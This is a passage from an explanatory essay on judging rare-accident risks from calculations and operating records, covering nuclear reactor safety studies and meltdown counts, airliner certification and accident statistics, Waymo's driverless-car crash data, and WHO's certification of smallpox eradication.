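Before anyone had done such a calculation, the US government asked experts to guess. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The experts thought the chance of such an accident was around one in a million per reactor-year. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

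Its successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the first full assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. It put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors running, that meant a one in 200 chance of a melt each year. WASH-1400 also called it "significant" that some 200 reactor-years had passed without a melt. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year, some 300 times the study's estimate.

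Specialists disputed the method from the start. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) recounts that Brookhaven, the preferred contractor, thought it "charlatanism" to predict such probabilities from so little data, and lost the work. After further criticism, the NRC commissioned a review from a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, September 1978) concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It objected that the study gave the figure too precisely, and that people were misusing such figures to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable.

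On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted much of the Lewis review's criticism. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, called the peer review inadequate and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The same day, the commissioners told staff to send out the study only with the Lewis review and the new statement attached (Chilk 1979, *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*). They did not abandon the study's method. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, defended the risk estimates in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, arguing that they were probably too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than four.

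Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had stopped, a relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water had escaped through it for more than two hours. WASH-1400 had foreseen this general kind of accident. In its calculations, small leaks, equipment upsets and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than a sudden break in one of the largest pipes, which was what most worried regulators at the time.

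They had not foreseen what the operators would do. Emergency cooling started automatically, but misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor held too much water, so they cut the flow. The study allowed for people who forgot a step or left a valve in the wrong position, but it made little allowance for people who deliberately turn down a working safety system. Similarly, the event tree in the example above has no branch for someone switching off a generator that had started.

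The NRC's chairman had told Congress that American reactors had run for about 440 reactor-years without an accident that seriously affected the public. The chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2 per cent if the true rate was one in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 20 per cent if it was one in 2,000. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely under the higher rate, which is substantial evidence from a single event, but it could still have been bad luck. A paper that shares the study's name, *WASH-1400* (1981), still argued from operating experience that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. One of the records it used included the US Navy's reactors.

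### The 1986 safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals based on the risks Americans already ran. For people living close to a plant, the possibility of a reactor accident should add no more than a thousandth to their risk of sudden death from other accidents, and no more than a thousandth to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. The NRC put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first limit is about one in 2 million a year.

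Checking a design directly against these limits requires calculating how radioactivity would spread and whom it would reach. The NRC therefore uses a simpler working figure of one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years. Raju reports a corresponding figure of one in a million reactor-years for accidents that also release a large amount of radioactivity.

The invented plant meets the working figure by a factor of ten if its generators fail independently, but narrowly misses it with the shared fuel tank. The difference comes entirely from the proportion of failures with a common cause. The analyst has to estimate that proportion, and an inspector could not determine it by examining the machinery.

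A plant's operating record can't confirm that it meets the goal either. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the melt rate is no higher than one in 10,000 reactor-years takes 30,000 reactor-years without a melt, and a reactor might run for 60. A reactor that exactly meets the goal has a 99.4 per cent chance of running for 60 years without a melt. One that is ten times worse has a 94 per cent chance, so a lifetime without a melt barely distinguishes them. The world's 20,000 reactor-years of operation would be too few even if there had never been a melt.

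Governments nevertheless cite much shorter records. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years. Raju points out that a fleet that averaged one accident per 1,000 reactor-years would have about a two in three chance of completing 394 reactor-years, a total India reached later, without an accident. The same reasoning applies to Belgium, Canada, China and South Korea, whose accident-free records at the end of 2012 ranged from 141 to 634 reactor-years.

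### How many cores have melted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects reports of nuclear incidents from its members but does not publish a full historical list, so researchers have to compile their own, and they disagree about which incidents to include.

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four core melts in power reactors: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They leave out military and experimental reactors, such as the one that burned at Windscale in 1957. Raju leaves out Dumfries, includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, and counts the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, recognises only two major accidents,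 Chernobyl and Fukushima.

The table gives each count and the rate originally calculated from it, using data up to 2011 or 2012. The last column divides 20,000 reactor-years by the same count, on the basis that no power reactor has melted since Fukushima.

| What is counted | Number | Rate to 2011 or 2012 | Rate over 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors with significant melting (Raju) | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 2,500 |
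| The same, with Fukushima as one (Raju) | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Reactors with a large release (Raju) | 5 | 1 in 3,049 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Core melts, with Fukushima as one (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Large releases, with Fukushima as one (Raju) | 3 | 1 in 5,082 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Major accidents (World Nuclear Association) | 2 | Not given | 1 in 10,000 |

Only the shortest list matches the NRC's working figure, and it does so by omitting Three Mile Island, where about half the core melted but little radioactivity escaped. Three Mile Island belongs on the list because the goal concerns core damage, though omitting it would be reasonable in a count of disasters.

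Raju calls it incorrect to treat Fukushima as a single accident, since all three reactors contributed to the operating years. He is right about the average meltdown rate. But when he and others calculate how much chance could have affected the result, they assume that meltdowns are independent. The three at Fukushima were not, because one tsunami flooded all three reactors, so Rose and Sweeting's choice to count them as one accident is better for that calculation.

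With so few accidents, chance strongly affects the observed melt rate. Rose and Sweeting's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one melt in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548. It excludes WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000 but includes EPRI's worst case, which is four times that rate. The United States alone had one melt in 3,731 reactor-years up to 2011, for which the same method gives an interval from one in 670 to one in 147,000. The underlying American rate could therefore be anywhere from about one-fifteenth of the goal to about 15 times the goal.

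### What statisticians make of the record

Raju asked whether the true rate could be as low as the manufacturers claim. At Areva's figure, all the world's reactors together should have had about 0.01 meltdowns by the end of 2012. Treating every rate as equally likely before considering the record, he put the chance of a rate that low at about 5 in 10^24, or 3 in 10^18 if the Fukushima meltdowns are counted as one event. When he allowed for reactors becoming safer with experience, the chance was still no more than one in 100 billion.

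Raju's calculation doesn't establish his conclusion that the record refutes the industry's method. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the rate he observed, but Areva claimed it for a new design, not for the reactors that had been running since the 1960s. Raju assumed that safety had improved at most fifty-fold, which excludes most of the improvement that Areva claims. He has shown that past reactors were less safe than Areva's figure would imply, but the risk estimates in earlier assessments of those reactors were also higher than Areva's. Rose and Sweeting list average results from German and American studies that range from one melt in 250,000 reactor-years to one in about 2,900. The highest of these estimates agrees well with the record.

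Raju has another argument that doesn't depend on counting meltdowns. Indian law lets the operator recover some of its compensation payments from a supplier of faulty equipment, up to a cap of about 25 billion rupees. If a reactor melts down once in 10 million years, insuring the full amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, a trivial sum for a power station. Suppliers refused to accept the liability anyway. Raju infers that they don't believe their own numbers, though a company might also refuse for fear that a future government would ignore the cap.

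It is harder to tell from melts alone whether reactors are becoming safer, so researchers turn to smaller incidents. In Rose and Sweeting's larger dataset, the yearly chance of an incident or accident fell from 0.01 per reactor in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A smaller list of 16 more serious events showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. The data may be more complete for some countries than for others. The United States had 54 recorded accidents, compared with about 15 expected at the rate in other countries, and Rose and Sweeting can't tell whether its plants had more accidents or reported more of them.

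Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured accidents by cost. They found 174 events, including some at mines and fuel plants, and focused on those that cost at least $20 million. The rate of such events fell until about the time of the Chernobyl accident, then levelled off at two or three a year per 1,000 reactors. After 1980 the typical loss was much smaller than before, but the largest losses were far larger. In their model, a loss ten times as big is only about three and a half times rarer. They estimated a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years.

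This forecast is fragile because Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of all the damage in the data. But the results still give reason not to treat a fall in small incidents as proof that core melts have become rarer, since ordinary mishaps became less frequent while the worst ones became larger.

Reactors have run for about 5,200 reactor-years since the end of 2011, apparently without a core melt. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, there would be about a one in four chance of no core melts over that period, so the record is only weak evidence that the rate is lower.

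### Old designs and other countries' plants

Defenders of risk assessment say that many of these accidents don't bear on modern reactors. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with no proper containment, and Fukushima's reactors dated from the 1960s. Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists also say many assessments cover only failures that start inside the plant during normal operation. An accident caused by an earthquake or a flood therefore doesn't show that those assessments were wrong.

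The sociologist John Downer objects that people can excuse any record in this way. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the type of reactor at Chernobyl made an accident like Three Mile Island "practically impossible". After Chernobyl, Western officials called it a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one. After Fukushima, many blamed Japan's regulators and an obsolete design. But an American company had designed those reactors, and 23 American plants still used the same model. Regulators had repeatedly reassessed the design by newer methods and declared it safe.

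Downer describes several other excuses. Some engineers said that Fukushima had not really failed, because the tsunami was larger than the plant was designed to survive. He replies that choosing which tsunami to design for is part of the assessment. Others blamed staff who broke the rules, but people in every large organisation sometimes break rules, and an assessment that assumes otherwise is wrong. Regulators also say that they have found and corrected the error. Downer accepts that each correction improves the next assessment, but nobody can say by how much, or how many errors remain.

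He concedes that all these defences contain some truth. Chernobyl's reactor could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, an instability that most Western reactors don't share, so an analyst of Western reactors has good reason to exclude it. To be consistent, the analyst would also exclude every accident-free year that reactors of that type have run. Excluding all old designs removes nearly all the core melts, but also nearly all the 20,000 reactor-years. A new design has no operating record, so neither past accidents nor past safety is evidence about Areva's figure of one in 1.4 million, which depends on the calculation alone. As with the particle colliders, the chance that the calculation is wrong may then matter more than its result.

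Little of this counts against using risk assessment to find weaknesses. An engineer who draws the event tree for the two generators will notice the shared fuel tank and can add a second, even if she doesn't know whether the shared tank causes one failure in 10 or one in 50. She needs the right number only to claim that the plant meets the goal.

### American licensing in 2026

The NRC is now giving calculated risk a larger part in licensing. Its older rules, Parts 50 and 52, were written largely for big water-cooled reactors, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules for any kind of reactor. The commissioners affirmed the new rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports, and it took effect on 29 April. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New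 Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive than the older rules, which companies can still use. The NRC says Part 53 gives companies more flexibility in design and operation on the basis of risk analyses, and expects it to make licensing faster and cheaper.

The NRC issued Part 53 during a larger overhaul of its regulations. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required the agency to complete a "wholesale revision" of them within 18 months, by late November 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026) describes one of the proposals that followed, which would let applicants rely, in some circumstances, on earlier approvals and tests of a design by the Departments of Energy and War.

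These steps change how a company may show that its reactor is safe enough, but they leave the figure of one in 10,000 unchanged. That figure is part of the NRC's policy and guidance and was never a legal limit in the older licensing rules. The version of Part 53 that the NRC published for comment in 2024 went further by asking applicants to propose their own measures of overall risk and the levels to meet, subject to the NRC's approval, so a company would help write the acceptance criterion for its own reactor.

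The executive order could also indirectly make the criterion easier to meet. It told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. If the NRC decided that low doses were harmless, analysts would predict fewer cancer deaths from the same release of radioactivity. A reactor that had missed the 1986 cancer goal might then meet it, even though the goal, the reactor's design and its chance of a meltdown had not changed.

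## Operating records of airliners and driverless cars

The world's reactors have too few operating years to confirm calculations of their risk. Airliners and driverless cars gather experience much faster. Airlines made about 38 million flights in 2025, and Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, drives about four million miles a week. Records that large can support claims that reactor records can't, but only after passengers have taken the risk.

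### Where one in a billion came from

Aviation regulators classify failures of an airliner's systems by how much harm they would do. The worst is a catastrophic failure condition, a failure or combination of failures that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. It must be "extremely improbable", which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains as something nobody expects to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. This means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, though the FAA may accept a result up to three times higher.

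The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and roughly estimated that failing systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Adding up the risk from every possible failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

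(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The result looks more exact than the guesses behind it. If an airliner had 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, its systems would cause a catastrophe once in a million hours. That is how often the British regulators thought severe accidents happened from all causes combined.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same values. It says that they are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because experience in service shows that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. Its defence of the values therefore relies on the accident record.

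### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and classifies each failure by its effect. A failure that significantly adds to the crew's workload is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill or seriously injure a few people about once in 10 million. For catastrophic failures, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of broken parts that would cause it. They then calculate the probability of each combination.

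In an FAA example, there is a one in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, and the part it backs up fails once in a million hours. Both are then out of action about once in a billion hours, which just meets the limit. As with the reactor's two generators, this multiplication works only if the failures are independent. The manufacturer therefore has to check whether both parts could fail together because one fault damages equipment installed close together, because of an outside event such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, or because of a mistake in design or maintenance.

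A low calculated probability of failure isn't enough for approval. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA also warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't meet the rule if experience suggests the failure can happen.

The number also leaves out mistakes by pilots and mechanics, because the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate how often they happen. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response isn't too demanding, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly, but this assumption failed in the Boeing 737 MAX.

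The calculation leaves out software errors too, because software, unlike a pump, doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. Testing every state of a complex system is impossible or would take too long. For such systems the FAA accepts "development assurance", evidence that the developers worked in a disciplined way. They have to define what the software should do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished design meets them. The worse the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. The FAA recognises an industry standard, DO-178, as an acceptable way to do it for software.

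When a manufacturer reports that a computerised flight-control system meets the limit, it combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a judgement that the programmers were careful. As Littlewood and Strigini argued, nobody has shown how often careful programmers achieve a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so only experience in service can show whether the combination works.

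### The airline accident record

Three organisations have published accident figures for 2025: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency; the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines; and the aircraft maker Airbus. The table's figures come from ICAO, IATA (2026) and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026).

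| Source | Flights covered | Flights in 2025 | Fatal accidents, 2024 | Fatal accidents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aircraft over 5.7 tonnes | 38 million | 10 | 4 |
| IATA | Commercial flights, including cargo and some charters, over 5.7 tonnes | 38.7 million | 7 | 8 |
| Airbus | Most jets with over 40 seats, and their cargo versions | 35.2 million | 4 | 3 |

ICAO reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60 per cent in a year, while IATA counts one more fatal accident than the year before. Both can be right because they include different flights. The fall ICAO reports is weak evidence of progress, because even if the risk had stayed the same, 14 accidents would split between the two years at least as unevenly as ten and four about 18 per cent of the time.

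The Airbus count omits the worst crash of 2025. In June, a Boeing 787 lost engine thrust after take-off and crashed, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Airbus leaves an accident out of its statistics until investigators have established the cause. Including this crash would raise the year's rate from 0.09 to 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights.

The change over decades is too large for such choices to matter. Jets had several fatal accidents per million flights in the early 1960s, compared with about 0.1 now, while the number of jet flights rose from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025. IATA's figures, which cover turboprops as well as jets, show one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights worldwide from 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025. If both periods had about the same number of flights, accidents fell from roughly 49 to 31. A difference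 that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. Fatal accidents are now so rare that five years of worldwide data are barely enough to show whether the rate is still falling.

A design certificate can explain only part of this record, because risk varies widely between operators and depends on how well people manage it. In 2025, IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, while other airlines had 3.09. Airlines based in North Asia had 0.16 and African airlines 7.86. Aircraft type accounts for some of the gap, since 71 per cent of the African airlines' accidents involved turboprops. Runways, maintenance and training also contribute.

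### Downer on stable designs

The sociologist John Downer, who criticised the excuses made after reactor accidents, accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable. In *Rational Accidents*, he asks how they can be so reliable if no test or calculation could have established it beforehand. Engineers fire birds into running engines, but they have to judge whether those birds, at that speed and angle, are enough like a flock over a runway. Every test differs from service in some way, and engineers can misjudge which differences matter.

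Downer's answer is that the industry became reliable by learning from experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, and investigators study the crashes. Each crash exposes a mistaken belief, and the correction stays useful because new aircraft closely resemble earlier ones. In a comment reprinted in *HS36 Bookshelf*, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes Downer as crediting "deep learning from past accidents" more than keen engineering design.

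Downer gives the example of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof in flight in April 1988. A flight attendant died. Engineers had expected cracks to grow slowly and any tear to stop at the reinforced frame. Instead, many tiny cracks along a joint linked up. The engineers' belief had been reasonable, and only the failure of an old aircraft that had made a great many flights showed that it was false. Inspectors then knew to look for the same cracking in other ageing jets.

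The opposing view is that analysis and testing made airliners safe. The best evidence for it comes from fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands and block dangerous ones. On Downer's account, such a large change in design should have been risky. Yet Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports that fatal accidents from loss of control have been 91 per cent rarer in these aircraft than in the previous generation, with no such accidents in the last decade. Their rate of fatal accidents from all causes, averaged over ten years, is 0.04 per million flights, about a third of the older generation's.

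Airbus has an interest in the comparison because it introduced this technology, on the A320 in 1988. Newer aircraft may also fly more often for richer airlines with better training. But a 91 per cent reduction is probably too large for these differences to explain, and it is in the kind of accident the computers were meant to prevent. The designers evidently understood something about loss of control before the new aircraft flew.

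They understood less about how pilots would use the new cockpit. Three A320s crashed in the type's first four years, including one near Strasbourg in January 1992 that killed 87 people. Investigators thought the crew might have selected a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. The display showed the two settings in a very similar way, and Airbus changed it.

So Downer probably gives design too little credit for making airliners safe, but he is more convincing about how people came to know that they were safe. Airbus supports its claim for fly-by-wire with the 293 million flights these aircraft had made by the end of 2025. If the flights averaged two hours, that is almost 600 million hours. At the recent rate, fatal accidents from all causes happen about once in 50 million hours. British regulators originally allowed one in ten million hours for system failures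 alone, so the record confirms that this target was met. But it is still too short to confirm a rate of one in a billion hours for any particular failure, which would take three billion hours without that failure.

The FAA's procedures also fit Downer's account. A manufacturer may support its assumptions with experience of similar systems on other aircraft, after allowing for the differences. When it modifies an approved aircraft, it must at least assess how the change affects the original safety analysis, though this assessment may be a simple statement that the analysis still applies. This saves work and preserves the value of the record if the change really is small. For a new kind of system without such experience, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or design, which the manufacturer can relax once it has data from service.

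If Downer is right, other industries can't match aviation's reliability just by copying its calculations. They would also need large fleets, slowly changing designs, and a public willing to keep using the technology while investigators learned from the accidents. Concorde, which had a small fleet and an unfamiliar design, carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, until one crashed near Paris in July 2000 and killed 113 people. Redesigning a technology every year may improve it quickly, but each redesign makes some of the earlier experience irrelevant, and nobody can be sure which part.

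Airlines could also lose their good safety record. IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the investigations required for accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer considers it ominous that a simple, preventable error let a panel blow out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. The industry had learned long before how to avoid such errors.

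### How far a driverless car has to drive

Driverless cars are at a much earlier stage, and their makers change the software often. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars kill no more than that takes

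3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years.

Even a much safer car could fail this test. If driverless cars killed 80 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers, they would cause an average of 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles and have a 55 per cent chance of completing that distance without one. A single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

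Kalra and Paddock's larger figure, 11 billion miles, is the distance needed to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers if their true death rate is 20 per cent lower. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 120 people and the driverless cars about 96. A count of 96 typically varies by about ten either way through chance alone, so a gap of 24 is just wide enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at 95 per cent confidence. Over one billion miles, the expected numbers of deaths would be 11 and 9, too close to distinguish from chance variation. The test fleet would need 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles.

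These distances shrink quickly when the event is more common or the improvement is larger. Americans are injured in traffic about 70 times as often as they are killed, so a company can estimate its cars' injury rate long before it can estimate their death rate.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in each kind of crash and the number of crashes avoided, and the table's other columns are calculated from these figures. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

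| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo counts every such crash that involved contact with one of its cars, regardless of fault, unless the car was properly parked. Companies must report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, so outsiders can check the counts, but the mileage figures come from Waymo. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The latest paper covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total, so reviewers have checked the method but not the newest results.

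The figures for human drivers cover everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties on the same kinds of road, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow.

The comparison group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars with fewer safety features. This is the right group for measuring Waymo's effect on today's streets. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison, but Waymo says no public mileage data exists for one. The choice of comparison group hardly matters for serious injuries. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many serious-injury crashes as the average driver, they would still have had 29 over the same distance, compared with Waymo's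 three.

Adjustments matter more for ordinary injuries. Many people never report a minor crash to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human rate by assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The reduction also varies between cities, mostly because human crash rates do. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo has 0.67 and 0.86, so its reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. The overall 82 per cent is partly due to San Francisco's high human crash rate, and it wouldn't necessarily hold in a town where people crash less often.

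Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles than human drivers would have had, and no injury claims. That study passed peer review. A later one, still under review when Waymo described it, covered 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was limited to drivers of recent car models, so better vehicles explain little of the difference. The check is not fully independent, because three of the first study's six authors also worked on Waymo's crash papers.

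The mileage is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes and fewer serious crashes than the average driver on these streets. It doesn't yet support any claim about deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people in 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's three serious crashes could include anything from no deaths to several.

Waymo also cannot rely on the 275-million-mile rule if it counts crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Blaming the stationary Waymo would be odd, but a comparison that excludes such crashes must also exclude those of blameless human drivers.

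Waymo has also studied deaths by simulating how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would avoid the fatal mistakes people make, but the sample contains only crashes between human drivers, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

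### Recalls and software updates

Driverless cars make mistakes of their own. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, a fault it had already corrected in an update some months earlier. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. In December, Waymo issued another software recall, for about 3,000 cars. By then, the Austin school district had reported repeated school bus violations, including several after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. In January 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

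The incidents with gates and school buses didn't add to the injury figures because nobody was hurt. A car can therefore have an excellent injury record and still drive in a dangerous way that hasn't yet injured anyone. A fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. The intervals in the table assume that crashes are independent, and a bad software update could make that assumption false for the whole fleet overnight.

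Updates also make it unclear how well the record applies to the current version. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions, as researchers often do when they study a safety feature across several makes of car. This is reasonable for measuring how many injuries Waymo has prevented so far. But a passenger tomorrow will ride with the current version, and earlier versions drove most of the 271.3 million miles. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired programs, only the miles since the last change would count.

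The results have at least been steady. According to Waymo (2026), the reduction in serious crashes was 92 per cent after about 170 million miles and 94 per cent after 220 million, and the reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent both times. The total number of serious crashes was three in both March and June 2026, so the cars drove about 50 million miles in those three months without adding one. Human drivers would have had at least eight over that distance. By the rule of three, the cars' rate of serious crashes in those months was probably below 40 per cent of the human rate. The count could still rise, because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after obtaining the police report.

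Past updates don't seem to have made the cars worse. That is some reason to trust the next one, but that trust is a judgement about Waymo's process, like the FAA's judgement of a software developer. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. The next table shows how much evidence of safety that mileage could provide. It lists the crashes or deaths expected at human rates, using the national rate for deaths.

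| Outcome | In 271.3 million miles | In one month |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 64 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 58 | 3.6 |
| Deaths | 3 | 0.2 |

A month would be enough to show that a version causes far fewer injuries than human drivers, and barely enough to show the same for serious injuries. It would provide almost no evidence about deaths, because a version ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one in six chance of killing no one in that time. The same problem affects AI models whose makers replace them every few months.

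Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using its own tests and acceptance criteria. It later uses the crash record to check whether those decisions were sound, but doesn't claim that the record shows the cars are safe enough. It also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Waymo can now show from its record that its cars meet the model's assumption of being at least slightly safer for injuries, but for deaths it still has to rely on its own assessment.

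## Cases in which success was declared

Makers of driverless cars never reach a point where they can stop checking, because the cars keep driving and the software keeps changing. With an infectious disease, there can be such a point. Every case of smallpox came from an earlier one, so once the last chain of infection ended, the disease couldn't start again by itself. On 8 May 1980, all 155 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted that the last chain had ended. Countries could then abandon routine vaccination, so if the declaration had been wrong, more people would have been left unprotected every year.

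### Two years without a case

*The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history by the campaign's leaders, explains how WHO chose its acceptance criterion. In 1962 its director-general proposed calling smallpox eradicated from a country after three years without a case, counted from the end of a satisfactory vaccination programme. In 1967 an expert group dropped the reference to vaccination and asked only whether the disease had stopped spreading. From 1971, WHO required at least two years since the last known case, with surveillance good enough to find any remaining cases.

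The experts chose a two-year waiting period without much discussion, and the official history calls the figure arbitrary. Experience later supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, and the longest of these gaps was about a third of the waiting period. WHO's smallpox staff came to believe that one year would be enough where surveillance was intensive, but they kept to two.

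Even weak surveillance is likely to detect a surviving disease if it continues for long enough. People with smallpox typically passed it on within two or three weeks, so a hidden chain that lasted two years needed at least 35 cases. If health workers had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing each case, they would miss all 35 about 2.5 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that each case had an independent chance of being noticed, which would be wrong if the whole chain stayed among people no health worker visited. But smallpox couldn't last long in a small, isolated group, because it soon ran out of people to infect. To survive, it had to reach larger towns, where many people would have seen it.

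The biology of smallpox made it possible to check for the virus by looking for sick people. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox became visibly ill, and the few who didn't were not known to pass it on. The virus never lay dormant in people, and no animal carried it. Yellow fever was an earlier candidate for eradication until researchers found in the 1930s that animals carried it too. Tuberculosis can lie dormant in a person for years, so a search for sick people would miss some infections.

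WHO also limited its definition of eradication to illness, which it could check. Some experts wanted the definition to include the destruction of every laboratory stock of the virus, but nobody could search every freezer in the world.

### Checking the searchers

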